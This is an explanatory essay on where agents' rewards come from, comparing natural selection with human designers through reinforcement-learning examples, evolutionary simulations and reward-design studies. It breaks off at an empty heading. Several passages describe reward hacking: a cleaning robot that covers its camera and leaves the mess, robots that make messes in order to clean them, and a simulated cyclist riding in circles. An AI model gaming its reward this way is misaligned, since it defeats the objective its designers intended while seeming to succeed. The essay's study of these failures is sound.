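# Natural selection and human designers as authors of an agent's reward

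## What does it mean to write an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a score. An agent, which may be an animal, a robot or a piece of software, does something and receives a score, called the reward, that marks the result as good or bad. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. The rule that assigns rewards to the agent's states or actions is the reward function. Psychologists first studied this kind of learning in animals. Computer scientists later turned it into algorithms, which engineers now use to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

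The mathematics doesn't specify where the reward function comes from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out that the algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the rewards, provided the numbers stay within bounds. They see this as a strength, because one theory then covers many kinds of motivation, but also as a weakness, because it puts off the question of why an agent has the rewards it has.

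Every reward function has an author, meaning the process or person that determines it. In animals the author is natural selection. Creatures that found food pleasant when hungry, and injury painful, left more descendants, who inherited these likes and dislikes. In artificial agents the author is a person or team who writes the reward function or sets up a procedure that produces it. An author in this sense need not have intentions. Natural selection has no foresight or goals, but it explains why sugar tastes good.

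### A robot learns to sweep

For example, a designer might build a small cleaning robot that starts each run in a hallway, next to a kitchen with a mess on the floor. At each time step, the robot is in some state (where it is and what its camera picks up) and takes an action, such as driving or sweeping. The world then moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward. If the robot is in the kitchen and its camera picks up no mess, the designer's rule gives it a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

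Under this rule driving into the kitchen earns nothing, though the robot cannot earn anything without doing it. What gets it through the door is learned value, an estimate of the reward still to come after each action in each state. Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated agents, stores this estimate as $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s_{t+1},b)\,\big]$$

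Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the current state and action, and $r_t$ is the reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little under 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The last term is the robot's highest estimate for any action $b$ in the state it has just reached.

Suppose, for example, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and one sweep clears the mess. On the first run, the estimate for driving in stays at 0, because the reward for it and all the estimates beyond the door are 0. Sweeping then earns a reward of 1, which raises its estimate to 0.5. On the second run, the estimate for driving in rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because sweeping is now worth 0.5. It reaches 0.45 after the third run and settles near 0.9 with repetition. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest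 estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one, because otherwise it might never discover sweeping.

By this point the robot heads for the kitchen, although the designer never gave it a point for going there. In psychology, a primary reinforcer is a stimulus that rewards or punishes an animal without any learning. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives pain and sweet taste as examples, because an animal escapes from the first painful stimulus it meets and finds a sweet taste rewarding the first time. The sight of a food becomes rewarding only once it has regularly come before the flavour, so it is a learned (or secondary) reinforcer. The robot's 1 point is a primary reinforcer, and being in the kitchen has become a secondary one.

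It is not always obvious whether a reward is built in or learned. An animal short of a particular vitamin comes to prefer foods that contain it, but according to Rolls it learns this preference rather than inheriting a taste for the vitamin. The animal shows no preference the first time it eats such a food. Its bodily state improves some time later, and it associates the improvement with the taste. So a reward's author fixes only the primary reinforcers, and the rest follows from those and whatever world the agent lives in.

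An animal's reward signals arise inside its body, for instance in the dopamine system. Singh and colleagues therefore reject, for animals, the picture often shown in diagrams of reinforcement learning, where reward arrives from the outside world. Sugar rewards an animal only because the animal's nervous system responds to it in a certain way, so writing an animal's reward means building part of the animal. The robot's reward likewise depends on a camera and some scoring code, and both can go wrong.

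### Standard, reward function, behaviour

The author's standard is whatever the reward stands in for. For natural selection, the standard is fitness, the expected success of an organism or heritable variant in leaving copies in later generations. For a human designer, it is the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the agent to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down.

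The agent can't readily measure either standard while it acts. An animal choosing between two fruits cannot sense how many great-grandchildren each would bring, and the robot has no instrument that measures "clean". The reward function therefore has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters. Sweetness stands in for nutrition, and a camera image for the state of the floor. That gives three layers, with the standard at the top, the reward function in the middle and learned behaviour at the bottom.

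| Layer | Animal | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Author's standard | Fitness | A clean kitchen |
| Reward function | Sweet taste rewards, pain punishes | 1 point when the camera shows no mess in the kitchen |
| Learned behaviour | Which fruit to pick and where to find it | Drive in and sweep |

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew up a similar scheme for artificial systems. Analytics India Magazine summarises its levels as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. "Wishes" suits a designer well enough but not natural selection, so the more neutral "standard" is the better word when discussing both authors.

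The reward function can differ from the standard. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a stock example from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a robot whose reward depends on not seeing any messes might close its cameras, or make messes in order to clean them up. The kitchen robot can show why learning would lead to covering the camera. Suppose that a bigger mess takes three sweeps. The point then arrives two steps after the first sweep, so that sweep is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Covering the lens earns the point immediately, so it is worth 1. Once the robot has discovered this option through a random action and its estimates have settled, it will usually cover its lens and leave the mess, even though the learning algorithm has worked perfectly.

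The fault in the robot's rule is misspecification: the reward function ranks outcomes differently from the intended objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it in much the same way, as a failure of the proxy to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. The ordering matters more than the numbers themselves, since a designer who doubled every reward would change nothing about which behaviour is best. (Getting single outcomes in the right order is not quite enough, though. An agent also weighs chances, and if the top outcome carries a hugely inflated score, a reckless gamble on it will beat a safe second best.)

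Reward hacking is exploiting such a fault to get high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. A reward can have the fault without the agent ever exploiting it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal test that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, which compares policies (complete rules for choosing actions). A proxy reward is "hackable" if, for at least one pair of policies, it strictly favours the one that the true reward ranks strictly lower. The 2026 paper also notes that passing or failing this test does not determine how well the trained policy will perform. The camera rule was hackable from the day the designer wrote it, but a robot that never discovers it can use its lens cap to block the camera keeps sweeping, and the floor stays clean. Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure) tends to work the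 same way, in that the proxy tracks the intended objective quite well until the agent gets good at raising the proxy.

A robot's behaviour can also diverge from its reward function. Suppose the designers repair the robot's reward by putting an accurate dirt sensor in the floor, where the robot cannot tamper with it, but the mess in every training kitchen is beside the fridge. A robot that learns to go to the fridge and sweep there will get full reward in training. In a new kitchen with the mess under the table, it will still drive to the fridge and sweep a clean patch of floor. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the reward was correct in training. This robot would get a reward of 0 in the new kitchen, whereas the robot with the covered lens gets 1.

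"Competent" matters in that definition, because a robot that bumps into the furniture has merely learned badly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tried to make the idea precise in 2022. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they ask whether assuming the agent pursues a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming it doesn't, and whether the agent earns low reward by the true measure. They define goal-directedness formally but leave "low" undefined, so borderline cases still require judgement.

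### Genes that specify goals

The layers fit animals only if genes influence behaviour partly through rewards, and Rolls bases his theory of emotion on the claim that they do. He defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit when they arrive, stop, or fail to arrive. The sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear, the end of a pain produces relief, and the loss of an expected reward produces anger if something can be done about it and sadness if not. Motivation is the state an animal is in while it is still working for the reward. These definitions are operational, and Rolls treats conscious feeling in a separate hypothesis.

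Rolls suggests that there are on the order of 100 primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes, though he grants that some of these may turn out to be learned. The genes specify the goal and the animal finds an action that reaches it, so a gene-specified reward can support an almost unlimited range of learned actions. A chicken that pecks at small grains shows the alternative, a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. Rolls argues that a genome could encode only a few such pairings, and that they would serve the animal poorly when circumstances changed.

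Rolls's test for a real reward follows from this. If a rat can learn either to raise its tail or to lower it for the same piece of food, the food is not tied to a fixed movement and is acting as a goal. A plant bending towards the light does not pass this test. Rewards also have to share a common scale, so that an animal chooses water over food when thirst is the more urgent threat to its fitness, and Rolls holds that evolution must have set their relative strengths. Much of this argument rests on what would be an efficient way to build an animal. That makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show what selection fixes and what learning adds in any particular species. This report's comparison needs only the weaker claim that selection has fixed some primary reinforcers and learning accounts for much of the rest.

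### Two early comparisons

The parallel between natural selection and a human designer is about as old as the idea of a learning machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He did not expect the first child machine to be right, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponded to hereditary material, and changes to that structure corresponded to mutations. He also wrote "Natural selection = Judgment of the experimenter".

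Turing hoped that an experimenter would be quicker than natural selection. He wrote that survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and that the experimenter should be able to speed it up by using intelligence. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would improve it. Turing had little evidence for this expectation. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

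Turing compared natural selection to the choice among whole designs, and the reward is at most part of a design. He discusses rewards a page later, under teaching. There, the machine has to be built so that a reward signal makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely, and a teacher sends those signals. So the human in Turing's scheme does one job that selection does for animals, settling what the learner is like at the start, and another that selection never does, responding to what the learner has just done. Turing also thought that rewards and punishments were not enough for a whole education, because without some other channel, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, and ends up very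 sore.

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins compared genes, which work too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment, to the programmer of a chess computer, who sets up the program beforehand and cannot help once the game begins. One way to prepare an animal for an unpredictable world is to build in a capacity to learn. Dawkins imagined the genes' instructions as a "list of things defined as rewarding", which included sweet taste, orgasm, mild temperature and a smiling child, and a second list of nasty things such as pain and nausea. The animal is to repeat whatever leads to things on the first list and avoid whatever leads to things on the second. This saves many detailed rules and copes with changes that those rules could not have covered. It still involves a kind of prediction, that sweet things will remain good for the genes' survival.

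The lists are a figure of speech, but the passage contains all the layers: gene survival is the standard, the lists are the reward function, and the animal's habits are what it learns. The passage suggests that the idea of genes specifying rewards was in *The Selfish Gene*, at least in outline, although Rolls writes that it was not. On this reading, Rolls added the connection to emotion and motivation and to the brain systems behind them.

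Turing and Dawkins both found the analogy useful, and it raises three questions. The first is how to describe failure. A designer who finds the lens covered can say she didn't intend this, but selection has no intentions, so it is unclear in what sense an evolved taste for sugar could be a mistake. The second is how rewards get corrected. A designer may be able to rewrite a rule in an afternoon, while selection changes rewards only as some animals leave more descendants than others. The third is whether one case is evidence about the other. People drink diet soda and decide not to have children, though selection shaped their rewards, and it is an open question whether that should change anyone's expectations about a machine whose rewards a person wrote.

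## How can natural selection write a useful reward without foresight?

Natural selection needs only births, deaths and inheritance to produce a useful reward function, as long as animals differ in what they find rewarding. For example, a species of small foraging animal might live among bushes with nutritious red berries. Most of the animals find the berries nearly tasteless, but a few have a mutation that alters a taste receptor and makes the berries taste slightly sweet.

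All the animals then learn in the same way throughout their lives. The mutation contains no information about where the bushes grow or how to reach the fruit. But a carrier that happens to eat a berry gets a small reward, so it tends to come back, and over the months it learns which slopes have the most bushes and when they fruit. An animal without the mutation also sometimes eats berries, but it has less reason to return.

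The carriers eat better, so on average they raise more young, and the young inherit the taste. Suppose that carriers start as 1% of the population and leave 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10% each generation, so carriers become the majority after 49 generations and exceed 99% of the population after 97. This calculation assumes that each animal has a single parent and ignores luck, which eliminates many useful mutations while they are still rare. New mutations also keep appearing. Some make the berries taste even sweeter and others make them taste bitter, and these mutations spread or die out in the same way.

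No step in this process is aimed at producing a useful reward. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and the animals pursue sweetness rather than descendants. The taste comes to track nutrition only because animals with other tastes left fewer young, not because anything measures the berry's nutritional value and adjusts the taste to match. Selection acts on a reward only through the life an animal leads under it, including everything it learns. A taste for berries would not help an animal that died before it found any, so how good a reward is depends on the learner that has it.

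### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. An agent's optimal reward function is the one that gives it the highest expected fitness, averaged over the environments it might live in. The formula comes from a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

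Here $A$ is the agent, including its memory and its learning algorithm. $R_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and $r_A$ is any one of them. $E$ is an environment, drawn at random from the possible environments with probability $P(E)$. The agent spends its life in $E$ learning from $r_A$, and its history $h$ is the record of what it observes and does. The angle brackets stand for the agent paired with the environment, which can produce many different histories because chance plays a part. The fitness function $F$ turns a complete history into one number, such as a count of offspring. The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages, one over environments and the other over histories, and $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average, $r^*_A$.

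In this formula, the agent learns from its rewards throughout its life and never observes its fitness $F$, which scores the life as a whole. The reward need not resemble fitness. But the set $R_A$ must contain a fitness-based reward, meaning one that gives points for exactly what fitness counts (1 for each birth, say), so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well as that one. Whether some other reward does strictly better depends on the agent and its world, and Singh and colleagues tested this in experiments.

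The formula is a standard for judging rewards, but natural selection doesn't compute it. Selection acts only on the variants that mutation happens to supply, in the environments their carriers meet, and what counts as fit can change with rivals and surroundings. A reward can spread because it beats the alternatives present at the time, even if a far better one was possible. Similarly, the arguments of Singh and colleagues require only that rewards confer an advantage over others, not that they be truly optimal.

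### A reward for drinking where only meals count

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a world of 6 by 6 squares, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One corner held food and another held water. Their positions varied between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 time steps. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step, so the agent couldn't just stay beside the food.

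The agent learned by Q-learning, like the kitchen robot. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which gives four possible conditions. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to these conditions, and estimated the average fitness that each one produced across sampled environments. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
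| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind, although thirst itself costs no fitness. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Fitness peaked at 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than having none. (The 1.0 looks odd, but it applies only when thirst returns just as the agent eats, so it probably matters little.)

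The penalty probably succeeds because it speeds up learning. If the reward depends on hunger alone, drinking earns nothing by itself, and its learned value has to spread back from later meals through all the squares between the food and the water. Even the shortest route between two corners takes five moves, and the chance of finishing it before thirst returns is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so many early trips end without a meal. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward on the very next step. One drink spares it 0.04 points a step for about ten steps, or roughly 0.4 points in total, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets for a step without hunger. A much larger penalty would make avoiding thirst more rewarding than eating. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but under these it did not eat often enough.

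The exact numbers mattered even among rewards that tracked fitness alone. A reward function that gave a positive value for not being hungry and 0 for everything else did very poorly. The researchers suggest that this was because it couldn't penalize hunger. The agent's initial estimates were all close to 0, so a small penalty for each hungry step would soon make the actions it had tried look worse than the ones it hadn't, and it would explore. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run, but here it seems to have greatly changed how quickly the agent found that behaviour.

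The experiment also shows what a reward can usefully contain and what the agent has to learn for itself. Every environment had food, water and the same rules about thirst, and the best reward function reflected those. The location of the water varied, so no single reward function could have specified it, and each agent learned its own route between the two corners.

The researchers chose what counted as fitness and which values to consider, then tested every combination. Nothing reproduced or mutated, so this was not natural selection. The experiment shows what sort of reward would have an advantage if it arose, but not whether a blind process would ever produce it.

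### Curiosity and a forgetful bird

In their next experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box could hold food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. Fitness again counted meals. In the harder version, both boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could do nothing to raise its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in any other situation (−0.05). The agent practised opening the boxes while they were empty, so it was prepared to eat when food arrived. At that point, an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes led to food.

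An observer might describe the agent's behaviour in the first half of its life as play, and animals do something similar. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones, while monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built this motivation in, which would make curiosity a primary reinforcer, although its benefits to reproduction may come much later. Exploration would be a secondary reinforcer if animals had learned that it leads to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. A secondary reinforcer also loses its power when it stops predicting a primary one, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its power.

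The biggest gap between fitness and a good reward appeared in a foraging experiment in the same paper. A simulated bird lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. It planned as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it did not take into account that it had just searched a corridor and found nothing.

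When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, the bird averaged 408.7. That function gave eating a weight of only 0.147, compared with 0.989 for doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. The eating reward failed because the bird's faulty model of the world predicted worms where it had found one before, so the bird got stuck. The novelty reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

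Fitness was therefore worse for this bird than no reward at all. A bird with a better memory would not have needed the correction. Engineers sometimes add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best under the original reward. Singh and colleagues point out that these could not have helped the bird, because the best plan it could form under its faulty model was the one that left it stuck.

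### Letting births and deaths choose

In these experiments, a researcher's program picked the winning reward. In other simulations, reproduction determines which rewards survive, which is closer to what happens in nature. David Ackley and Michael Littman published an early example in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, it evolved secondary reward functions directly, so it is less relevant to where primary reinforcers come from.

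A more direct test comes from Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Their agents were discs that moved around a two-dimensional world and ate food. Each agent had a store of energy, which rose by 1 with every item of food and fell with time and movement. An agent with little energy was more likely to die, and one with plenty was more likely to reproduce. The researchers never gave the agents a fitness score. Each agent received the reward

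$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it ate at that step and $|a_t|$ is how hard it pushed itself along. A child inherited its parent's two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, with small random changes. It did not inherit anything its parent had learned, and had to learn to forage from scratch.

The weights started close to 0, so the first agents had almost no preferences. After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the agents in all five runs found food rewarding, and most had a food weight above 4, where the maximum was 10. So unequal survival and reproduction can produce a sensible primary reinforcer from weights near 0.

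The other weight, on movement, was less predictable. It made movement slightly unpleasant in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly rewarding in the other two, which wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, though it may hinder adults that already know how to forage.

The strength of selection mattered too. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average instead of about 6,300, and the food weight barely rose. Agents there could eat well whether or not eating was rewarding. The researchers also added a poisonous food that drained energy. Selection reliably produced the most important reward, for eating normal food, but in most runs it also produced a smaller positive reward for eating the poison.

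People still designed much of this simulation. Kanagawa and Doya decided that the reward would depend on food and movement, and selection only set the weights. They also tuned how much energy the agents used so that populations would survive. When they doubled the energy needed for movement, all ten of their test populations died out. The result shows that selection can adjust a reward within a form that already exists, but it does little to explain how animals first came to have reward systems.

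The same researchers added predators in a later preprint, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025). The reward now had a weight for seeing a predator and another for seeing prey, and both species evolved. Prey often evolved a negative weight for seeing a predator, which works like an inborn fear. But in two of the five runs under the standard settings, most prey ended up finding the sight of predators rewarding. Prey in those runs also evolved a strong attraction to one another, and the researchers suggest that living in groups made it less necessary for each animal to avoid predators.

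They looked for support in a single run, where the prey had split into two lineages. One kept to larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply from nearby predators. The two coexisted for millions of steps, although the solitary lineage eventually became more numerous. With only five runs, the grouping explanation remains a hypothesis. Still, the simulation shows that the same pressure to survive can favour quite different rewards, depending on what else an animal finds rewarding.

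Fear also depended on the type of danger. Predators with larger mouths, which caught prey more easily, produced stronger fear. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits that drained 10 units of an agent's energy, the agents evolved no fear of them. The researchers take this as a sign that active hunters were important, but the pits also differed from predators in that they didn't kill agents outright.

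Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, examined what happens when an established reward becomes harmful. His simulated animals, called Ents, ate plants, mated and died. He gave them rewards for eating and reproducing, and a reward of 0.3 for picking up useless coins. He then added more and more coins, until collecting them left too little time to find food and mates. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations collapsed. Half of these populations could keep learning, but their learning was still driven by the same harmful reward.

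Bailey then let mothers pass on altered rewards. If a mother had earned more from a source than was normal for Ents of her age, her offspring got a higher reward for it, and if she had earned less, they got a lower one. The mothers that collected the most coins therefore raised the coin reward for their offspring, but they had fewer offspring, so their increases reached few descendants while the decreases spread. The coin reward fell to 0.04 or below on average, and 18 of 22 populations survived. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward rose to its maximum.

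These results depend on inheritance that works faster than ordinary genetic mutation. The mothers' own experience determined how the rewards changed, which is closer to cultural inheritance. Bailey also chose the starting rewards by hand, and all the Ents shared a single learned policy, so the simulation does not separate one animal's learning from the others'. Even with this faster inheritance, when the Ents' bodily traits could also evolve, none of the 12 populations survived the faster increase in coins, though 9 of 12 survived a slower one.

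### Why not reward fitness itself?

Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but an animal cannot be rewarded directly for leaving them, because it cannot observe its fitness, much of which depends on what happens after its death. The closest event it could register is the birth or survival of its young.

A reward for surviving offspring comes too late to teach an animal much. Bailey considers a simulated animal that receives a large reward for each one. Before receiving any reward, it would have to find food, grow, find a mate and keep its young alive, and it is unlikely to do all of this by chance. Rewards for food and warmth arrive within seconds, so the animal can learn from them thousands of times before it is old enough to breed. An animal also cannot learn from its own death, as Kanagawa and Doya note. A penalty for being eaten would therefore be useless to it, but fear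 at the sight of a predator comes while it still has time to run.

A proxy can also make up for weaknesses in the learner, as the novelty reward did for the bird. Singh and colleagues describe this as a major function of rewards for things like play and exploration. They add that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough if an agent lived long enough in an unchanging world, and had a learning algorithm and a representation of its surroundings good enough to reach the best behaviour eventually. But fitness depends on the whole life, including the years spent learning, so an agent that learned the right behaviour late could still be less fit than one that learned it early.

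Economists reached a similar conclusion by modeling nature as a principal and the animal as its agent, much like an employer and a worker the employer cannot supervise. Arthur Robson (2001) and Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) developed this approach. In these models, nature "chooses" the animal's utility function, which ranks possible outcomes, and the animal chooses what to do. Utility corresponds roughly to reward, although economic models often assume an agent that reasons about its options instead of learning by trial and error.

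Samuelson and Swinkels's central result, quoted by Singh and colleagues, is that an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better if it valued only its expected number of descendants than if it also valued eating and sex. Such an agent would eat exactly when eating helped, so a liking for food could only distract it. For an agent without that understanding, it is evolutionarily useful to value intermediate steps such as eating and sex.

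No real animal comes close to the understanding that this condition requires. A young animal does not know that sugar contains energy, and it could not learn by experimenting within one lifetime how sugar affects its number of grandchildren. Over many generations, animals that enjoyed the taste of sugar tended to leave more descendants, and the young animal inherits that enjoyment. A reward for something other than fitness can therefore increase fitness more than a reward for fitness itself would. This advantage is an average over the environments in which the reward spread, so it may not hold in a new one.

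## How much foresight do human designers use?

Natural selection tests whether a taste is useful only through the lives of animals that have it. The designer of the kitchen robot has other ways to test a reward. She knows she wants a clean floor, so she can compare a rule with that goal before building anything. She can also think about cases that no robot has tried yet, and might notice within a few minutes of considering the camera rule that a covered lens also shows no mess. If a robot misbehaves, she can look up its learned estimates and find that covering the lens is worth 1. This is much harder with a large neural network, which spreads what it has learned over millions of numbers. Sometimes she can prove that a change to the reward is safe before any robot learns from it.

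The evidence suggests that designers use a good deal of trial and error to write most rewards.

### A bonus with a guarantee

The kitchen robot earns nothing until the floor is clean, so it learns slowly. An obvious remedy is to add a bonus for entering the kitchen, say 0.3 points. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a mess that takes one sweep, driving in and sweeping is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. But the robot could also drive in and out repeatedly, collecting 0.3 on every second step. That is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so a robot that learns well will keep driving in and out instead of sweeping.

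Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ then earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the hallway has a potential of 0 and the kitchen 0.5. Driving into the kitchen earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and driving out again loses 0.5 points. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a trip in and out earns nothing overall. The end of the run has a potential of 0, so the final sweep earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Driving in and sweeping is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without the bonus.

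The cancellation is general. Arriving in a state adds its potential to the total and leaving subtracts it, which leaves only the potential of the starting state $s_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds for any bounded potential when $\gamma$ is below 1. The robot can't choose where it starts, so the bonuses change the value of every plan by the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to bonuses of the wrong form. In a 1998 case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist points for riding towards its goal but deducted none for riding away from it, and it learned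 to ride in circles.

How much the bonus helps depends on the potential. The best potential is the true value of each state, which is 0.9 for the hallway and 1 for the kitchen. Every correct move then earns 0 and every mistake loses points at once, so the robot never needs to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little need for the robot to learn them, so in practice she might use something rougher, such as the distance to the goal.

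The proof covers environments that nobody has tried, and natural selection has no equivalent. Natural selection might produce a bonus of the safe form by luck, but it would keep the bonus only for its effects on animals that had already lived. The proof's guarantee is narrow, though. It preserves whatever the original reward ranks highest, so under the camera rule, covering the lens would remain the best plan. It also concerns the best policy, which an agent with limited time may never find.

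### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had used trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design one, mostly PhD students and other students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in Singh and colleagues' Hungry-Thirsty world. The runs were shorter than in the original, at 200 steps, and 18 participants had a smaller, 4-by-4 grid. Participants set the same four reward values and also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

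The researchers checked each participant's reward function by computing the best policy under it and measuring how often that policy kept the agent from being hungry. They compared this rate with that of the best policy under a plain reward for not being hungry. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the participants wrote a reward that did not describe the task.

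The main cause was a habit of judging each condition by itself. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Although this ranking seems sensible, the best policy under these numbers is to drink forever and never eat, because a learning agent adds up its rewards. If it stays beside the water and keeps drinking, it collects 0.3 on most steps, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

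The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found avoids this trap, because a hungry agent loses 0.01 points a step even when it isn't thirsty. Their program found it by trying thousands of combinations, without reasoning about how rewards accumulate, and the combinations that left agents hungry scored badly. The participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, so the comparison is unfair to them. Agents in the earlier experiment also lived far longer, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, scoring whole lives seems to catch a mistake that people tend to make when they think about one moment at a time.

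Nearly all the participants (97%) added a hint about drinking or hunger, although every available algorithm could learn the task without one. Booth and colleagues later tested 107 of the participants' reward functions on several algorithms. For two algorithms, the best reward function gave 1 point for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. A reward of the same form had done very poorly in Singh and colleagues' simulations, which used a different learner.

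Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward function works can depend heavily on the learner. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learning agent did with each. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). They call a reward overfitted if it suits one learner at the expense of others. Among 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers ignored each participant's own choice of algorithm, so some of those submissions may still have been the best for the set-up the participant was using.

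When engineers tune a reward function by trial and error, they can overfit it to the learning algorithm they are using. They often keep the reward function and replace the algorithm, and the reward function may not suit the new one. In an animal, the same close fit would count as adaptation. The animal inherits its tastes together with the brain that learns from them, so it does no harm if the tastes suit only that brain.

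Half of the participants identified a specific fault at least once before changing their reward values. One realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too heavy, because the agent would incur it on its way back to the water. Turing expected an experimenter to have roughly this advantage over random mutation. It helped, but it was often not enough, even in a world of 16 or 36 squares.

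### Driving rewards that favour a crash

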